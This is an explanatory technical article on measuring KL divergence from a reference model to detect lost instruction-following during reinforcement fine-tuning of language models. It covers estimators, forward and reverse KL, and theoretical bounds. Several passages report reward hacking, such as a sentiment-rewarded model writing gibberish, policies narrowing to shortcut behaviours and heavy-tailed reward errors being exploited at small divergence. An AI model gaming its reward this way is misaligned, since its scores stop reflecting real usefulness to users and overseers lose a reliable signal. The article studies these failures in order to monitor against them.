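# KL divergence from the base model as a measure of lost instruction-following during reinforcement fine-tuning

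## Reinforcement fine-tuning, instruction-following and the reference model

Reinforcement fine-tuning is a late stage of language model training. The model answers prompts, a program or a second model scores the answers, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. This can improve a model's results in mathematics or programming considerably, but it can also make the model worse at doing what users ask, such as keeping to a word limit. Many teams therefore monitor the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence during training, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) that researchers follow it closely because a very large value can indicate a bug or a broken model.

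### From completing text to following instructions

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Pretraining sets those probabilities by making the model predict the next token across an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. This makes the model good at continuing documents, but not necessarily at answering questions. Asked for the capital of France, a pretrained model might continue the pattern by asking for the capital of Germany. Lambert also gives a real example, in which Llama 3.1 405B, a large pretrained model from Meta, was given the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It named George W. Bush, then continued with executive orders, plant-breeding treaties and facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training Llama 3.1 further, gave Bush's name and the dates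 of his two terms, then stopped.

The first step of that further training is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts with good responses and wrap each exchange in a chat template, a fixed layout of special markers that show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. They then train the model to predict the responses token by token, using the same loss function as in pretraining but not counting the prompt tokens towards it. By Lambert's account, OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022 needed roughly 10,000 such examples. Tülu 3 used about a million, followed by about a million preference pairs (two responses to one prompt, with the better one marked) and a short run of reinforcement learning on about 10,000 prompts.

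Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate texts from another source. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses, and each response gets a score as a whole. The model, viewed as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, is called the policy, and the responses it generates are called on-policy data. In training from human feedback, the score comes from a reward model, a network that developers fit to people's choices between responses. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks whether the response is right, and the score is often just 1 or 0.

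A score of that second kind depends only on the answer. If the shift towards correct derivations also makes the model wordier or makes it always use one layout, no term in the reward penalises the change.

Much of this work uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each prompt, the policy samples a group of responses, 64 in the original experiments. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the advantage, which applies to every token in that response. If a checker passes 16 of 64 responses, each correct one gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update raises the probability of tokens with positive advantages and lowers that of tokens with negative ones, with a clip that removes the incentive to move any token's probability too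 far in one update. If all 64 responses earn the same reward, the advantages are zero and the prompt provides no training signal about the task. GRPO saves memory by using the group's mean reward as the baseline instead of a second network that estimates the expected reward.

### The objective and its penalty

For two distributions *P* and *Q* over responses *y*, the KL divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_y P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

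The KL divergence of a model *P* from a model *Q* is the average of the log-ratio of *P*'s probability to *Q*'s, over text sampled from *P*. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero only when the two models assign the same probabilities, and swapping the models generally changes its value. When *P* is the trained model and *Q* is the reference model, it is called the reverse KL, which is the form used as a penalty in training.

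The fixed model in second place is the reference model, usually the checkpoint at which reinforcement learning began. The usual objective, in the form that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives it, is expected reward minus a weighted divergence:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

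Here *x* is a prompt from the training set, *r* is the reward, π is the policy and π<sub>ref</sub> is the reference model. The KL coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalises divergence from the reference model. *DeepSeekMath* used β = 0.04. For any β above zero, the best possible policy reweights the reference model towards higher-reward responses by multiplying each response's probability by exp(*r*/β) and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one.

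*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives a toy example in which two policies earn the same reward but differ in their KL divergence from the reference model. There are five possible responses, three of them correct. The reference model gives the correct ones probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18, so it is right half the time. One policy drops the two wrong responses and doubles the probabilities of the other three, which gives a KL divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats. The other gives the first correct response every time, which gives a divergence of log 10, or 2.30 nats. Both earn a reward of 1, so the objective is equal for both when β, the coefficient on the KL penalty, is zero. At β = 0.04, the objective is 0.97 for the first policy and 0.91 for the second.

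The first policy has lost nothing useful. All 0.69 nats of its divergence come from getting the answer right. The basic difficulty with using KL divergence to measure harm is that it adds up changes in probability whether they are improvements, side effects or damage.

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues used a KL penalty mainly to keep the policy where the reward model's scores were still valid and to keep the text coherent, not to measure lost instruction-following. They took the penalty from earlier work by Jaques and colleagues. Without it, a model rewarded for positive sentiment wrote gibberish like "easily easily easily!", which the sentiment classifier rated 99.97% positive. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, kept a per-token penalty for much the same reason,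 to limit over-optimisation of the reward model.

When a program checks the answer, there is no learned reward model to exploit, so that reason for the penalty is much weaker. Dymetman notes that some recent work drops the penalty, while Lambert reports that most training from human feedback still includes it as of 2026. A team that sets β to zero can still log the divergence. Even a positive β does not determine the divergence. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different values, so in some experiments they adjusted β during training to reach a target.

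### What counts as following an instruction

In the broad sense, a model follows an instruction when it does what the user asked, in the way they specified. People can judge this, but doing so is slow and carries some expense, and they disagree about requests such as "write with a funny tone". Most research on reinforcement fine-tuning uses a narrower sense. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a benchmark containing only instructions that a short program can check. Its 541 prompts cover 25 types of instruction, including word counts, required or forbidden keywords, all-lowercase text, a set number of bullet points and output in JSON (a data format). One prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink, where and when, and includes the instruction "Use less than 487 words." The program counts the words but does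 not check whether the answer about the rink is correct.

The benchmark reports prompt-level accuracy, the share of prompts in which the response meets every checkable instruction, and instruction-level accuracy, the share of individual instructions met. Each has a strict and a loose version, which makes four scores. The loose version also checks the response after removing asterisks, the first line (such as "Sure, here it is:"), the last line, or any combination of these, and passes it if any variant passes. This prevents some unfair failures but also allows some false passes, since a response that is slightly too long may fit once it loses a line. In 2023, the same GPT-4 responses scored 76.9% on strict prompt-level accuracy and 85.4% on loose instruction-level accuracy. Comparing papers that report different versions can therefore introduce an error of 8.5 percentage points.

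With 541 prompts, a prompt-level accuracy near 80% has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so a drop of one or two points in a single run may be sampling noise.

A bigger worry is that IFEval tests only one checkable part of instruction-following. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) wrote 58 new checkable constraints and found that most models had overfitted to IFEval's 25 constraint types. The 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 scored 82.4 on IFEval and 28.9 on the new set. They also trained a slightly earlier Tülu checkpoint by reinforcement learning, with constraint-following as the reward. Its IFEval score rose from 81.1 to 92.2, but its score on AlpacaEval 2, where another language model judges general response quality, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. Given a request for a tiramisu recipe in which no word may appear twice, models trained this way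 tend to put the constraint ahead of the recipe. A model's IFEval score can therefore hold steady or even rise while the model becomes less useful to the person asking.

### Two meanings of "base model"

Papers that measure divergence from "the base model" use the term differently. In some, it means the raw pretrained network, before any instruction tuning, while in others it means the checkpoint from which reinforcement learning started, which has often already been through supervised fine-tuning and preference training. "Pretrained model" is the unambiguous term for the raw network, and "reference model" is the unambiguous term for the fixed model in the KL formula, which can be either.

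What a rising divergence can mean depends on how well the reference model already follows instructions. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) applied GRPO directly to ten pretrained models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, many of them weak at following instructions. They trained each model on only about 8,000 mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and no reward for format. They report significant gains on IFEval afterwards. Part of the gain may have come from the models learning to end their responses, which they often failed to do early in training. A response that never ends cannot satisfy an instruction to stay under 487 words, for example. The models could only improve by moving away from their starting points, so treating that divergence as lost instruction-following would have mistaken an improvement for a decline.

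Distance from a pretrained model is not a reliable measure of improvement either. In the same experiments, Mistral-7B-v0.1's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 21.2% to 75.0%, but an unusually large share of its outputs reached the length limit. The researchers found incoherent text in a mixture of languages in its responses.

When a run starts from an instruction-tuned checkpoint, as *DeepSeekMath* did, the reference model can already follow instructions. For the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3, Pyatkin and colleagues report IFEval scores of 72.8 after supervised fine-tuning, 81.1 after preference training and 82.4 at the end. If a model that scores 81 then trains on mathematics alone, the reward does nothing to preserve what it learned in earlier stages, and the KL penalty, if there is one, is the only term in the objective that ties the model to its old behaviour.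 A rising divergence is then at least a plausible warning of lost instruction-following, and it makes sense to ask whether the two track each other mainly for runs of this kind. It is only a warning, since Tülu 3's last stage was also reinforcement learning and its score rose slightly, by less than the sampling noise.

Some pretrained models already follow instructions fairly well, so reinforcement fine-tuning that starts from one of them can also weaken that ability. Zeng and colleagues report this of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and attribute it to the large amount of synthetic text in its pretraining data. The reference model can also change during training. In the iterative version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath*, each round begins by making the current policy the new reference model, which resets the divergence to zero. The divergence could then be small even if instruction-following had declined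 over several rounds, so readers need to know which checkpoint was the reference to interpret a divergence figure.

When the reference model is fixed and instruction-tuned, it is still unclear whether models that diverge further from it generally lose more of their ability to follow instructions, as some researchers report for forgetting in general. It is also unclear whether the loss is gradual or sudden. If instruction-following declines steadily as the divergence rises, a team can choose a limit and stop training there. If it holds up for thousands of steps and then collapses within a few, a limit helps only if the divergence rises before the collapse.

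## Ways of measuring the divergence, and how they disagree

The KL value usually plotted on a training dashboard depends on which model generated the text, the formula used for each token, whether the token values are summed or averaged, the prompts, and the reference checkpoint. Teams choose differently, often by accepting a library's defaults. Some of these choices change only the size of the number, but others can change which of two runs appears to have moved further from its starting point.

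### Forward and reverse

Reverse KL, KL(trained || reference), is the form used as a penalty, and it averages over text generated by the trained model. Forward KL, KL(reference || trained), averages over text from the reference model. Reinforcement learning already samples from the trained model, so reverse KL needs only an extra pass through the reference model. Forward KL needs text from the reference model, but a team can generate that text once and score every checkpoint on it.

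The two directions differ most when one model writes things that the other almost never does. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, illustrate this with a simulation in which normal distributions stand in for language models. The reference has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The trained model keeps 95% of its probability there and moves 5% to a second peak six standard deviations away. In a language model, the second peak might be a stock answer that the reference would almost never give. Forward KL is 0.0505 nats and reverse KL is 0.704, about fourteen times as much.

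Forward KL stays small because the trained model still gives every outcome at least 95% of its old probability. The log-ratio therefore cannot exceed −log 0.95, or 0.051, wherever the other 5% went. Reverse KL averages over the trained model's own samples, and one in twenty of those comes from the new mode, where the log-ratio is about 15. When the modes are well separated, with ε as the share moved and Δ as the distance, Li and colleagues give the approximation

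$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{trained}\,\|\,\text{reference})\approx\varepsilon\left(\log\varepsilon+\tfrac{\Delta^2}{2}-1\right)$$

This gives 0.70 at a distance of 6 and 1.40 at a distance of 8, while forward KL stays near 0.05.

Losing a mode has the opposite effect. When the simulated reference has two modes and the trained model keeps only one, forward KL is 8.31 and reverse KL is 0.689, close to log 2. Li and colleagues therefore call forward KL the monitor for forgetting and reverse KL the monitor for invention. This rule of thumb is useful, but forward KL rises when a model loses any behaviour, including bad behaviour. In Dymetman's toy example, the policy that simply stops giving wrong answers has infinite forward KL because it gives zero probability to responses that the reference sometimes writes. A model that is getting worse at following instructions may also forget and invent at once,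 dropping the short answers that users asked for and adding unrequested boilerplate.

Li and colleagues found the same disagreement in real models. They trained two Qwen3 models with GRPO for 300 steps on one reward at a time, either for correct mathematics or for responses under 200 tokens. They measured both divergences from the starting model, in nats per token, on 256 held-out prompts.

| Model and reward | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
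|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, correctness | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, brevity | 3.47 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-4B, correctness | 1.01 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-4B, brevity | 4.18 | 0.15 |

The 4-billion-parameter model moved about four times as far from the base model under the brevity reward as under the correctness reward when measured by reverse KL, but less than a quarter as far when measured by forward KL. Li and colleagues did not test instruction-following, so we can't tell from these runs which direction of KL tracks it better.

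In the simulation, the two directions of KL divergence give the same value when a whole distribution shifts slightly without gaining or losing a mode. A gap between them therefore suggests some other kind of change, so logging both is useful if resources allow. A gap does not prove that a new mode has appeared, because the two values can also differ when a model becomes more or less certain of its answers.

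### Estimating the value from samples

An exact value would require a sum over every possible response, so training software estimates it from sampled tokens. For a token that the trained model has sampled, let *r* be the reference model's probability for it divided by the trained model's. The usual estimators come from a 2020 note by the researcher John Schulman:

$$k_1=-\log r,\qquad k_2=\tfrac12(\log r)^2,\qquad k_3=r-1-\log r$$

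The k1 estimator is the log-ratio itself, and it is unbiased, meaning that it gives the right answer on average. The k3 estimator adds *r* − 1, which averages zero over the trained model's samples, so k3 is also unbiased, but none of its terms can be negative. The k2 estimator is an approximation that works only when the models are close, as *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) explains. *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) extends this to forward KL, where again only k1 and k3 are unbiased.

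For example, at a position where only two tokens are possible, the trained model might give token A a probability of 0.8 and the reference model might give it 0.5.

| Token | Trained | Reference | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.470 | 0.110 | 0.095 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.916 | 0.420 | 0.584 |
| Average over the trained model's samples | | | 0.193 | 0.172 | 0.193 |

The true reverse KL is 0.193 nats and the forward KL is 0.223 nats. The k1 and k3 estimators both average to the reverse KL here, while k2 averages 11% too low. Single k3 values are less noisy than single k1 values, with a standard deviation of 0.20 compared with 0.55.

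These averages are right only if the tokens come from the trained model. According to PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, a documentation page for its reinforcement learning library, k3 on tokens from any other source is still nonnegative but doesn't estimate the KL divergence in either direction. In the example above, if the tokens come from the reference model, k3 averages 0.339, which matches neither direction. This problem arises in practice because many large training systems generate responses with a slightly outdated copy of the policy while the current copy is being trained.

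The low noise of k3 also depends on *r* staying near one. In *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials*, Re, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) compared estimators on a small GPT-2 model they had trained to write positive film reviews, using 512 prompts and 4,000 responses to each. The plain log-ratio averaged 6.69 nats, and estimates from a single response had a standard deviation of 3.32. Adding Schulman's correction, the *r* − 1 term that turns k1 into k3, raised the standard deviation to 35.67, because *r* can be enormous when the reference model assigns a response a much higher probability than the trained model does. Such responses are rare, but one of them can dominate the average.

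A different fault of the plain log-ratio, as Amini, Vieira and Cotterell point out, is that it can give a negative estimate of KL divergence, which cannot be negative. A dip below zero on a dashboard may therefore be only sampling noise. Their paper, *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025), proposes keeping the sampled response but computing, at each position, the exact KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions over the whole vocabulary. In the film-review test, this reduced the standard deviation from 3.32 to 2.05. Across eight model comparisons, Re and colleagues found that the method lowered the variance on 98.5% of prompts, typically to about a fifth. They also constructed a counterexample to the 2025 paper's claim that it can never raise the variance.

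Computing the exact next-token divergence requires storing the full distribution at every position, which takes a lot of space. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) lists options that need less storage, including keeping a few extra sampled tokens or only the *K* most probable ones. The top-*K* version merges all remaining tokens into one entry, and *Contrastive Reinforced Policy Optimization via Privileged Self-Distillation* (2026) proves that the result never exceeds the true divergence. The error is usually small, since the merged tokens hold at most 1% of the probability in current models when *K* is 100. Still, a team that switches to this method partway through a project could see the measured divergence drop slightly even though the model hasn't changed.

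### The logged value and the penalty

An estimator can measure the divergence correctly and still produce the wrong gradient for training. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) traces this to where the software puts the KL term. The software can subtract the estimate from the reward, treating it as a fixed number, or add it to the loss and differentiate it. The correct gradient has two parts, one from how the estimate changes on the text already sampled and one from how the policy's choice of text changes. Putting the term in the loss keeps only the first part, and putting it in the reward keeps only the second.

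The gradient of k1 itself averages to zero over samples from the policy, so adding k1 to the loss contributes only noise. Subtracting k1 from the reward gives the correct gradient for reverse KL. GRPO adds k3 to the loss, and the average gradient of k3 at each token is the gradient of forward KL. A GRPO dashboard can therefore show reverse KL while the penalty acts to reduce forward KL at each token.

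The two-token example shows that the same β can impose very different penalties, depending on the estimator and where it is placed. When the trained model gives token A a probability of 0.8, the gradient with respect to A's logit (the raw score that the model converts into a probability) is 0.22 for reverse KL and 0.30 for k3 in the loss. When that probability rises to 0.99, the gradients become 0.045 and 0.49, so k3 in the loss pulls the model back about eleven times as hard as reverse KL does.

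Shah and colleagues tested k1 and k3, each in the reward and in the loss, by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics with β from 0.05 to 1. With k3 in the reward, accuracy partly or wholly collapsed at every value of β. With k1 in the loss, some runs were unstable. The other two combinations trained steadily, and k1 in the reward gave better models than k3 in the loss. At β = 0.05, Qwen trained with k1 in the reward scored 6% higher in relative terms on mathematics and 19% higher on college science questions. On Llama, the relative gains were 16% in mathematics and 4% in science. The science questions test general knowledge, so these results do not establish that either setting preserves instruction-following better.

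### Per token or per response

The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log-ratio is the sum of the tokens' log-ratios. The KL divergence for whole responses is therefore the expected sum of the next-token divergences, and it tends to grow with length. The effect is large for reasoning models, which write a long trace of intermediate steps before they answer. If a model diverges from its reference by 0.005 nats per token, a 200-token response accumulates 1 nat and a 4,000-token trace accumulates 20.

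Dividing KL by response length puts short and long responses on a common scale, but it can also reverse a comparison. Li and colleagues divided by length because a model trained for brevity may write far shorter responses than one trained for correctness. Their fully trained Qwen3-4B models averaged 9 tokens with a brevity reward and 310 without it. At those lengths, the reverse KL figures in the table above come to roughly 38 nats per response for brevity and 313 for correctness. The brevity run is four times as far from the reference per token but only about an eighth as far per response.

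Per-token KL can also be averaged in more than one way. Suppose one response has 10 tokens at 1 nat each and another has 1,000 tokens at 0.01 nats each. Pooling all the tokens, as Li and colleagues do, gives 0.02 nats per token. Averaging within each response first, then across responses, gives 0.505. Software bugs can also distort the KL value without causing an error message. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of small-budget runs, lists one in the training library veRL, which counts the padding after a response as real text if the response never produces an end marker.

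For a reasoning model, the chain rule of KL divergence separates the trace *z* from the answer *a* to a prompt *x*:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(z,a\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z,a\mid x)\big)=\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(z\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z\mid x)\big)+\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(a\mid x,z)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid x,z)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the divergence of the traces. The second is the divergence of the answers when both models continue from the same trace. A team can estimate each term by adding up the per-token divergences in only that part of the response.

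Total divergence and average divergence per token both track the answer's divergence poorly when the answer follows a long trace. Suppose a 4,000-token trace contributes 20 nats and a 100-token answer contributes 5. If the answer's divergence doubles, the total rises by only a fifth, from 25 nats to 30, even though the answer is where a user would notice a broken word limit. If instead the trace doubles in length at the same divergence per token, the total rises to 45 nats and the overall average falls from 0.0061 nats per token to 0.0056, although the answer's divergence hasn't changed.

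Logging the answer term separately helps, but it misses changes in the answer that come through the trace. Suppose the trained model's trace no longer mentions the user's word limit, and the model writes an overlong answer. If the reference model would do the same after reading that trace, the answer term is near zero even though the answer breaks the instruction. The divergence between the two models' final answers, regardless of the traces that led to them, is more relevant and can never exceed the total divergence. It is hard to estimate because many different traces can lead to the same answer. *Generalized Distributional Alignment Games for Unbiased Answer-Level Fine-Tuning* (2026) proves that no formula based on a fixed number of sampled answers can be unbiased for every possible answer probability. The expected value of any such formula is a polynomial in that probability, whereas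 the KL calculation uses the logarithm of that probability, which falls without limit as the probability approaches zero.

### Which prompts

Most dashboards measure KL on the training prompts because training already generates responses to them. In a run on mathematics, the model is supposed to change on those prompts, so the measured KL combines the intended improvement with any damage. It may also miss damage elsewhere, since the model could stay close to the base model on mathematics problems and still respond differently to a request for three bullet points.

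Verma recommends measuring divergence on a small batch of held-out prompts, unrelated to the training task and fixed at the start of a run. Every 25 to 50 steps, the team runs the batch through the current model and a reference, masks the padding, and computes forward KL between their output distributions. The reference can be the starting model or an earlier checkpoint. Verma estimates that a full set of such diagnostics, which also tracks the model's internal activations, takes about 9% of a run. Because the inputs stay the same, a change in the value reflects a change in the model. If neither model wrote the text, though, the probe measures forward KL at each token of that text, which is not the forward KL of whole responses.

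Verma warns against using the KL value as an absolute measure of capability, because a higher value means only that the model has changed more. Verma compares runs only at the same training step, alongside validation results, and advises against comparing values across datasets or reward functions. KL measured on neutral text can also miss a loss of instruction-following. A model could predict ordinary prose almost exactly as before and still ignore a word limit, because ordinary prose contains none to obey.

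A more direct approach is to measure the divergence on prompts where the behaviour in question should appear. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) did this for safety-related behaviour, comparing reasoning models with their instruction-tuned starting points on prompts about matters such as toxicity and privacy. It notes that a limit on average KL may not prevent harmful changes on rare inputs. For example, if 1% of prompts contain a format instruction and the divergence on those prompts rises by 2 nats, that raises the overall average by only 0.02 nats. For instruction-following, the equivalent test set would consist of prompts with explicit constraints, like those in IFEval. A high divergence on these prompts could reflect either better or worse compliance, so the team would also have to score the responses.

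### Which reference

When a run repeatedly resets its reference model, as iterative GRPO does, the logged KL measures only how far the policy has moved since the last reset. The curve becomes a sawtooth whose height depends partly on how often the resets happen. Some teams reset deliberately to let the policy keep moving.

The sum of the peaks can be lower or higher than the total divergence, because KL divergences from successive stages do not add up to the overall divergence. In the two-token example, let the probability of token A rise from 0.5 to 0.8 and then, after a reset, from 0.8 to 0.95. The reverse KL of the two stages is 0.193 and 0.094 nats, which sum to 0.287, while the final model's divergence from the original is 0.495. If the probability instead goes from 0.5 to 0.8 and back to 0.5, the stages sum to 0.416 nats, but the total divergence is zero.

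The remedy is to keep the original checkpoint and measure against it as well, even if the penalty uses a newer one. Re and colleagues did this for three successive rounds of preference training on Google's Gemma 2. They compared the model after each round with the original to measure accumulated drift, and after the second and third rounds with the model from the round before to measure local drift. Accumulated drift is more relevant to lost instruction-following.

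Some systems also log a KL value that does not involve a reference model. *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* describes StableReinforce, a method from Thinking Machines Lab that uses forward KL from the sampler, the copy of the model that writes the responses, to the learner, the copy that training updates. This divergence can stay near zero even when the model ends the run far from where it started, so it cannot replace divergence from the reference model.

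### What a comparable figure states

Re and colleagues describe their measurements in enough detail for another team to repeat them. For Tülu 3, they estimated the reverse KL of the preference-trained 8-billion-parameter model from its supervised fine-tuning checkpoint, in nats per response. They sampled 100 responses to each of 512 AlpacaEval 2 instructions, at temperature 1 and without filtering out unlikely tokens. Responses stopped at an end marker or after 256 tokens, and both models received identical input tokens. They also report the estimators and numerical precision they used.

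Changing any of these details can change the number, so "KL = 0.05" in one paper and "KL = 5" in another could come from the same model. Researchers reporting a figure from a training run should also give the training step, the dates of any reference resets, and which copy of the model generated the text. For a reasoning model, they should specify whether the figure includes the reasoning trace. Verma adds that the run record should include the KL estimator and whether it is used in the reward or the loss, because β alone is not enough to identify the penalty used in training.

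## What theory says a divergence figure can guarantee

A small enough divergence from the reference model guarantees that the trained model follows instructions nearly as well as before. But the divergence has to be far smaller than those in the previous section, and the guarantee covers only the kind of prompts on which the team measured the divergence.

### A bound on lost performance

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, prove a bound for a model that has learned one task and then trains on another. Let *B* be the gap between the best and worst possible scores on the old task, *H* the maximum response length in tokens, and *D* the mean forward KL per token, KL(reference || trained), on the old task. For prompt-level accuracy on IFEval, a response either passes or fails, so *B* = 1. The bound is

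$$|\text{change in average score}|\;\le\;B\sqrt{\frac{HD}{2}}$$

The proof takes four steps.

1. Fix one prompt and compare the two models' distributions over whole responses, *P* for the reference and *Q* for the trained model. Their total variation distance, TV, is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any set of responses. The responses that obey an instruction are one such set, so the pass rate cannot fall by more than TV. For a general score, the average changes by at most *B* times TV.
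2. Pinsker's inequality converts this distance into a divergence: TV is at most the square root of KL(*P* || *Q*)/2.
3. The next step is to average over prompts. The square root is a concave function, so by Jensen's inequality the average of the square roots is at most the square root of the average. The mean divergence over prompts is therefore enough.
4. By the chain rule from the previous section, that mean divergence equals *H* times *D*.

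With *B* = 1, *H* = 500 and *D* = 0.001 nats per token, the bound allows a loss of 0.5, so a model that passed 80% of prompts could now pass as few as 30%. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.05 requires *D* = 0.00001, or 0.005 nats per response, because making the bound ten times smaller requires a divergence a hundred times smaller. Above 2 nats per response, the bound exceeds 1, the largest possible loss, and so guarantees nothing. The Qwen3 runs in the previous section diverged by 0.15 to 4 nats per token. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality is tighter at large divergences but still allows a loss of 0.997 at 5 nats per response.

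A better proof would not help much, because some drops in instruction-following really do produce this little divergence. Suppose the reference model follows an instruction 80% of the time and the trained model follows it 70% of the time, with the relative proportions of responses unchanged within the compliant and noncompliant groups. The forward KL is 0.026 nats per response, or about 0.00005 nats per token over 500 tokens. At that divergence, Pinsker's inequality allows a loss of up to 0.113, and the true loss is 0.10. Conversely, a model can diverge by many nats by rewording everything it writes and still keep to every word limit.

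The bound also shows why a flat KL curve early in a run is weak evidence that instruction-following is intact. Luo and colleagues expand the divergence around the old weights and find that it grows with the square of a small weight change. Doubling the change quadruples *D* but only doubles the loss that the bound allows. Scores can therefore start to fall in proportion to the weight change while the divergence is still near zero.

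### The prompts behind the number

In the bound, *D* is an average over the old task's prompts and the reference model's responses to them. The KL in a GRPO run is computed on the training prompts. Luo and colleagues argue that this KL can be used in place of *D* only when the two sets of prompts are sufficiently similar.

The two numbers may still be correlated, because a network uses the same weights for all prompts and a change on mathematics usually comes with changes elsewhere. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) relies on this in using divergence on the new task to predict forgetting on old ones. The correlation is an empirical regularity that does not follow from the bound, and the vision-language experiments of Luo and colleagues are evidence against it.

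Shenfeld and colleagues prefer to measure divergence on the new task, partly because nobody can measure it on all the earlier tasks of a large model. Measuring it on instruction-following alone is manageable, since IFEval has only 541 prompts. But a team that has those prompts can also run the trained model on them and count the passes. This measures the loss directly, so a bound on it is of little use.

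The guarantee requires prompts from the old task for either direction of KL. Total variation is symmetric, so the same proof works for reverse KL, which averages over text from the trained model.

### The amount of change and its direction

Even on the right prompts, the bound limits the size of a change in score, not its direction. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) apply this to a KL penalty of weight β when the checker sometimes passes wrong answers. They assume idealised training in infinitely small, noise-free steps, so the penalised objective never falls. Since the reward cannot exceed 1, a run that starts at the reference model with a pass rate of *p*₀ cannot diverge from it by more than (1 − *p*₀)/β nats per response. Pinsker's inequality then limits how much the probability of any fixed set of bad responses can change.

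For a model that starts with a 50% pass rate and trains with the coefficient from *DeepSeekMath* (β = 0.04), the limit on divergence is 12.5 nats, which is too loose to rule out any amount of harm. Capping the change at 0.05 would require a β of at least 100. At that setting, even the best possible policy passes only 50.25% of the time, so the model would learn almost nothing.

The penalty can also undo improvements. Moya and colleagues give an example with one prompt and two responses, one right and one wrong, where the checker accepts both. If the policy has come to favour the right response more than the reference does, pulling it back towards the reference increases errors. Their example uses a related penalty on the ratio of the two probabilities, but a KL penalty would pull the same way.

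They also prove, more generally, that no rule can guarantee fewer accepted errors without risking fewer correct responses if it uses only what a run can log without extra labels, including prompts, responses, rewards, probabilities and gradients. This is because there could be a second world in which the accepted right answers are wrong and the accepted wrong answers are right. The checker would give the same rewards in both worlds, so the logs would match and the rule would make the same update. An update that reduces errors in one world would therefore reduce correct answers in the other.

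If "correct" includes respecting the user's word limit and the reward ignores word limits, the KL curve looks the same whether or not the new style of answer breaks them. Moya and colleagues propose auditing some of the accepted responses for correctness. For instruction-following, scoring a small set of checkable prompts during the run would serve as this audit.

Reverse KL also rises little when a policy drops a behaviour, as the simulation in the previous section showed. A policy can therefore narrow to a few "shortcut" behaviours with little increase in reverse KL, as *ARMOR* (2026) points out, provided the reference already showed them. If the reference breaks a format instruction 30% of the time, a policy that always breaks it, but keeps the relative probabilities of the responses that do so, has a reverse KL of only 1.2 nats per response. Over 500 tokens, that is 0.0024 nats per token,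 even though the policy has completely lost the behaviour.

### Rewards with heavy-tailed errors

The penalty was originally meant to keep a policy where the reward model's scores could be trusted, but it can fail to do even that. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) split the reward into the true value of a response and an error. They prove a result for the case where the reference model's rewards are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of exceeding *x* falls more slowly than any exponential as *x* grows. In that case, for any reward level and any positive divergence, however small, some policy earns a higher average reward than that level while diverging from the reference by less than that amount.

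A policy can raise its average reward with little divergence by very occasionally producing an enormous reward. Suppose the reference model's reward exceeds *x* with probability 1/*x*². Raising the probability of rewards above 10,000 to 0.1% adds at least 10 to the average reward and about 0.01 nats to the KL divergence. Raising the probability of rewards above one million to 0.001% also adds at least 10 to the average, but only about 0.00015 nats to the divergence. As the threshold rises further, the divergence needed for the same gain shrinks towards zero.

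The reward rises, but the true value of the responses ends up no better than the reference model's. This failure is different from a loss of ability. IFEval accuracy lies between 0 and 1, so at such small divergences it can hardly change on those prompts, however extreme the reward.

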